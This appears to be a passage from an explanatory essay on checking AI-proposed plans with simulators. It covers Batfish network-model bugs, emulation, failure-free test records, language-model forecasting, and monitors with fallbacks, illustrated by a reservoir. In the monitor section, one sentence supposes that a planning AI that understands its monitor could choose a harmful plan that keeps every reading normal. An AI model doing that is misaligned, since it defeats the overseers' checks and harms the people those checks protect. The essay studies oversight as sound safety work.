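Most of the model's errors came from router behaviour that manufacturers hadn't documented. For example, a manual may not explain what a router does when its configuration tells it to apply a routing policy that nobody has defined. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't guarantee that the model matches reality, but users now seldom report errors in it. Even an imperfect model has been useful. One engineer thought a change would affect two routers, but found with Batfish that ten needed new settings.

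Outsiders have found many more bugs. In *Metha*, Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021) automatically generated valid configurations and compared the predictions of several network tools with the behaviour of real router software. They found multiple new bugs in every tool's models, and the developers confirmed most of them. Krentsel and colleagues counted more than 800 issues filed over seven years against Batfish's network model and the code that reads configurations. The count includes crashes and missing features as well as wrong predictions.

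When Krentsel's team tried Batfish on 1,500 configurations from Google's network, it couldn't process any of them, because they all used features it doesn't support. This is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the engineer knows she has no answer. A wrong answer given without warning is worse, and the team soon found one. They connected three routers in a row, each with a simple configuration. Batfish predicted that the middle router couldn't reach the first, but with the manufacturer's own software it could. Batfish had ignored a configuration line that assigned an address, because it came before the line that switched the connection into the right mode. The real software accepts the lines in either order.

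In that case, Batfish would have rejected a good configuration. A similar mistake could make it approve a bad one, so its model isn't a sound overapproximation, even though people designed the routers it models.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend *emulation*, in which engineers run the manufacturers' router software on ordinary servers, let it compute its routes, and then check the result with Batfish. A copy of a 30-router section of Google's network, with millions of recorded routes, settled about three minutes after the software started. Emulation removes the need to guess how the software interprets a configuration, but it doesn't reproduce hardware faults, and one run may miss problems that depend on the order in which messages arrive. Testing every combination of broken links takes too much computing time because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

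The results are preliminary. The accuracy tests used small networks and compared emulation with Batfish, not with what later happened on a live network, so a validation score of 2 seems right for now. A company that regularly compared its emulator with its own network could earn a 3.

Some failures also involve equipment outside any one company's model. On Google's network, one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid message that crashed another manufacturer's routing software and caused a partial outage. An emulation that included both routers might have revealed the problem. But if the second router belongs to another company, the engineers may not know which software it runs.

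### How much does a clean record prove?

Perhaps a simulator could earn trust through its record, whatever is inside it. Suppose people have carried out n plans that it approved, and none has gone wrong. If each plan has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

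(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that fewer than 1 plan in 10,000 fails, the operators need about 30,000 plans in a row without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

| Plan | Time needed for 30,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Network changes, at 3,000 a day | 10 days |
| Hours of grid dispatch, on one grid | 3.4 years |
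| Year-long economic policies, in one country | 30,000 years |

Even this bound is weak for the grid. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour would mean almost one failure a year. To show that failures happen less than once a decade, the operators would need 30 years without one.

People easily read too much into a test record with no failures. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues give this example and conclude that the rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of completing the million miles without a failure.

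The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases to come. Twenty-four hours of dispatch on one mild day are closer to one trial than to 24. The technology itself can also change conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. They think developers should assume that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before.

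Evidence is scarcest for the plans that matter most. A novel plan has no similar earlier trials. If an AI proposes a new way to restart a grid after a blackout, 30,000 hours of ordinary operation are evidence about a different task. Nobody carries out a rejected plan, so nobody sees how it would have turned out. The reservoir's operators therefore can't count how many good plans they have rejected, and they may loosen the limits because they have forgotten what the limits were for.

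Catastrophic plans are even harder to test a simulator on, because people can't deliberately carry them out to see whether it recognises them. An operator might try milder versions, but would have to extrapolate from small failures to large ones, as the engineers did with the foam that hit Columbia. The simulator is also more likely to be wrong about the best-scoring of many plans than its average record suggests, because a plan can score best by being good or by having faults that the simulator misses.

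### Could a language model do the predicting?

Nobody has equations for offices, markets or governments like those for a power line. A language model is a tempting way to simulate plans that involve them, because it can at least produce a prediction for almost any plan described in words.

One way to test this is to describe a situation and an action to the model and ask what changes. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with simple text-based games, and GPT-4 predicted at best about 60 percent of the non-trivial changes correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to current ones. But small errors still add up over a long plan. If a model is right 99 percent of the time at each step, and one error spoils everything that follows, it gets a 100-step plan right only 37 percent of the time.

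Another test is to ask about real events that haven't happened yet, which is hard to cheat on because the answers can't be in the training data. On ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, expert human forecasters initially did better than the best language models, though that result is also old.

Even an excellent forecaster may be a poor plan simulator. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that predicting what is likely to happen is different from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose a central bank raised interest rates in 20 of the last 100 years, and high inflation followed in 12 of them. In the other 80 years, high inflation followed in 8. A forecaster should then put the probability of high inflation at 60 percent after a rate rise and 10 percent otherwise.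 But the bank may have raised rates because it saw inflation coming, and inflation might have been even worse if it hadn't. A government that mistook the forecast for the effect of raising rates could decide not to raise them when it should.

A fair test would therefore compare the predicted and real effects of randomly chosen actions. Engineers could easily run this test for network changes, because an emulator can supply thousands of answers, but they also need a language model least there because they already have the emulator. A language model would add most for economic policies, but governments can rarely choose those at random, and the results take years.

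If the language model that checks a plan resembles the one that proposed it, both may overlook the same danger. Ammann leaves open how far AI can speed up formal modelling, because this depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. Her programme addresses this by having the AI produce proofs that a small, trusted program can check. That protects against mistakes in the reasoning, but people still have to judge whether the world model and the specification are right.

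### What a monitor and a fallback can rescue

Operators can approve a short stretch of a plan, compare what happens with what the model allowed, and stop if the two disagree. That way they don't have to trust a prediction for the whole length of the plan. Monitoring is useful even when the model comes with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and a monitor can check some of those while the plan is running.

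The reservoir could have a spillway that takes 15 minutes to open, after which the level falls whatever the river is doing. The operators read the gauge every 15 minutes and open the spillway if it ever shows 7.2 metres. They no longer have to assume that the river will raise the level by at most 0.5 metres an hour. Suppose they assume a limit of 1 metre an hour instead. In the worst case, the gauge shows just under 7.2 metres when the true level is 7.4. The water can then rise by 0.25 metres before the next reading and by another 0.25 while the spillway opens:

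highest level = 7.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 7.9 m

The AI can now start the four-hour plan that the verifier had to reject. If the river raises the water level by 0.3 metres an hour, the gauge does not reach 7.2 metres until the plan ends. In the cloudburst that would have made the dam overflow, the gauge reaches 7.2 metres after about 1.7 hours, and the spillway opens in time.

With this arrangement, the verifier checks whether the fallback can still recover the situation, which is stricter than checking whether the situation is safe now. A level of 7.8 metres is safe, but it leaves too little time to open the spillway. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a possible target for the programme.

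This is a large gain for a simulator because the operators have replaced a four-hour forecast with an assumption about the next half hour, and they can test that assumption against every storm on record. A monitor also automates the warning that NASA requires when analysts use a model outside its tested range.

But the fallback has to work when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier wrongly approves 1 plan in 100 and the spillway fails 1 time in 100, Dalrymple and colleagues' arithmetic for independent failures gives a combined rate of 1 in 10,000. If the cloudburst that makes the model wrong also washes branches into the spillway, the failures aren't independent. In the extreme case, where every such storm blocks the spillway, the combined rate is still 1 in 100.

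A monitor also detects only what it measures. An operator watching only the water level wouldn't notice that the plan was drying out a wetland downstream. If the AI that makes the plans also understands the monitor, it could find a harmful plan that keeps every reading normal.

Engineers changing a network can set each router to restore its old settings unless it receives a confirmation within ten minutes. As long as the timer runs on the router itself, this works even if the change cuts off the engineers' access. A power grid has reserve generators and automatic switches, but failures can spread from line to line faster than an operator can respond. The backup therefore has to be automatic, and the engineers have to validate it too.

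The economic policy gains much less. A government can publish its assumptions, check them against monthly figures and promise to cancel the policy if the assumptions prove wrong, but the figures arrive late and some effects may take more than a year to appear. By the time unemployment passes the agreed limit, firms may have closed and people may have lost their homes. Cancelling the policy wouldn't undo that harm, so the government would still be relying on the simulator's forecast for most of the year.
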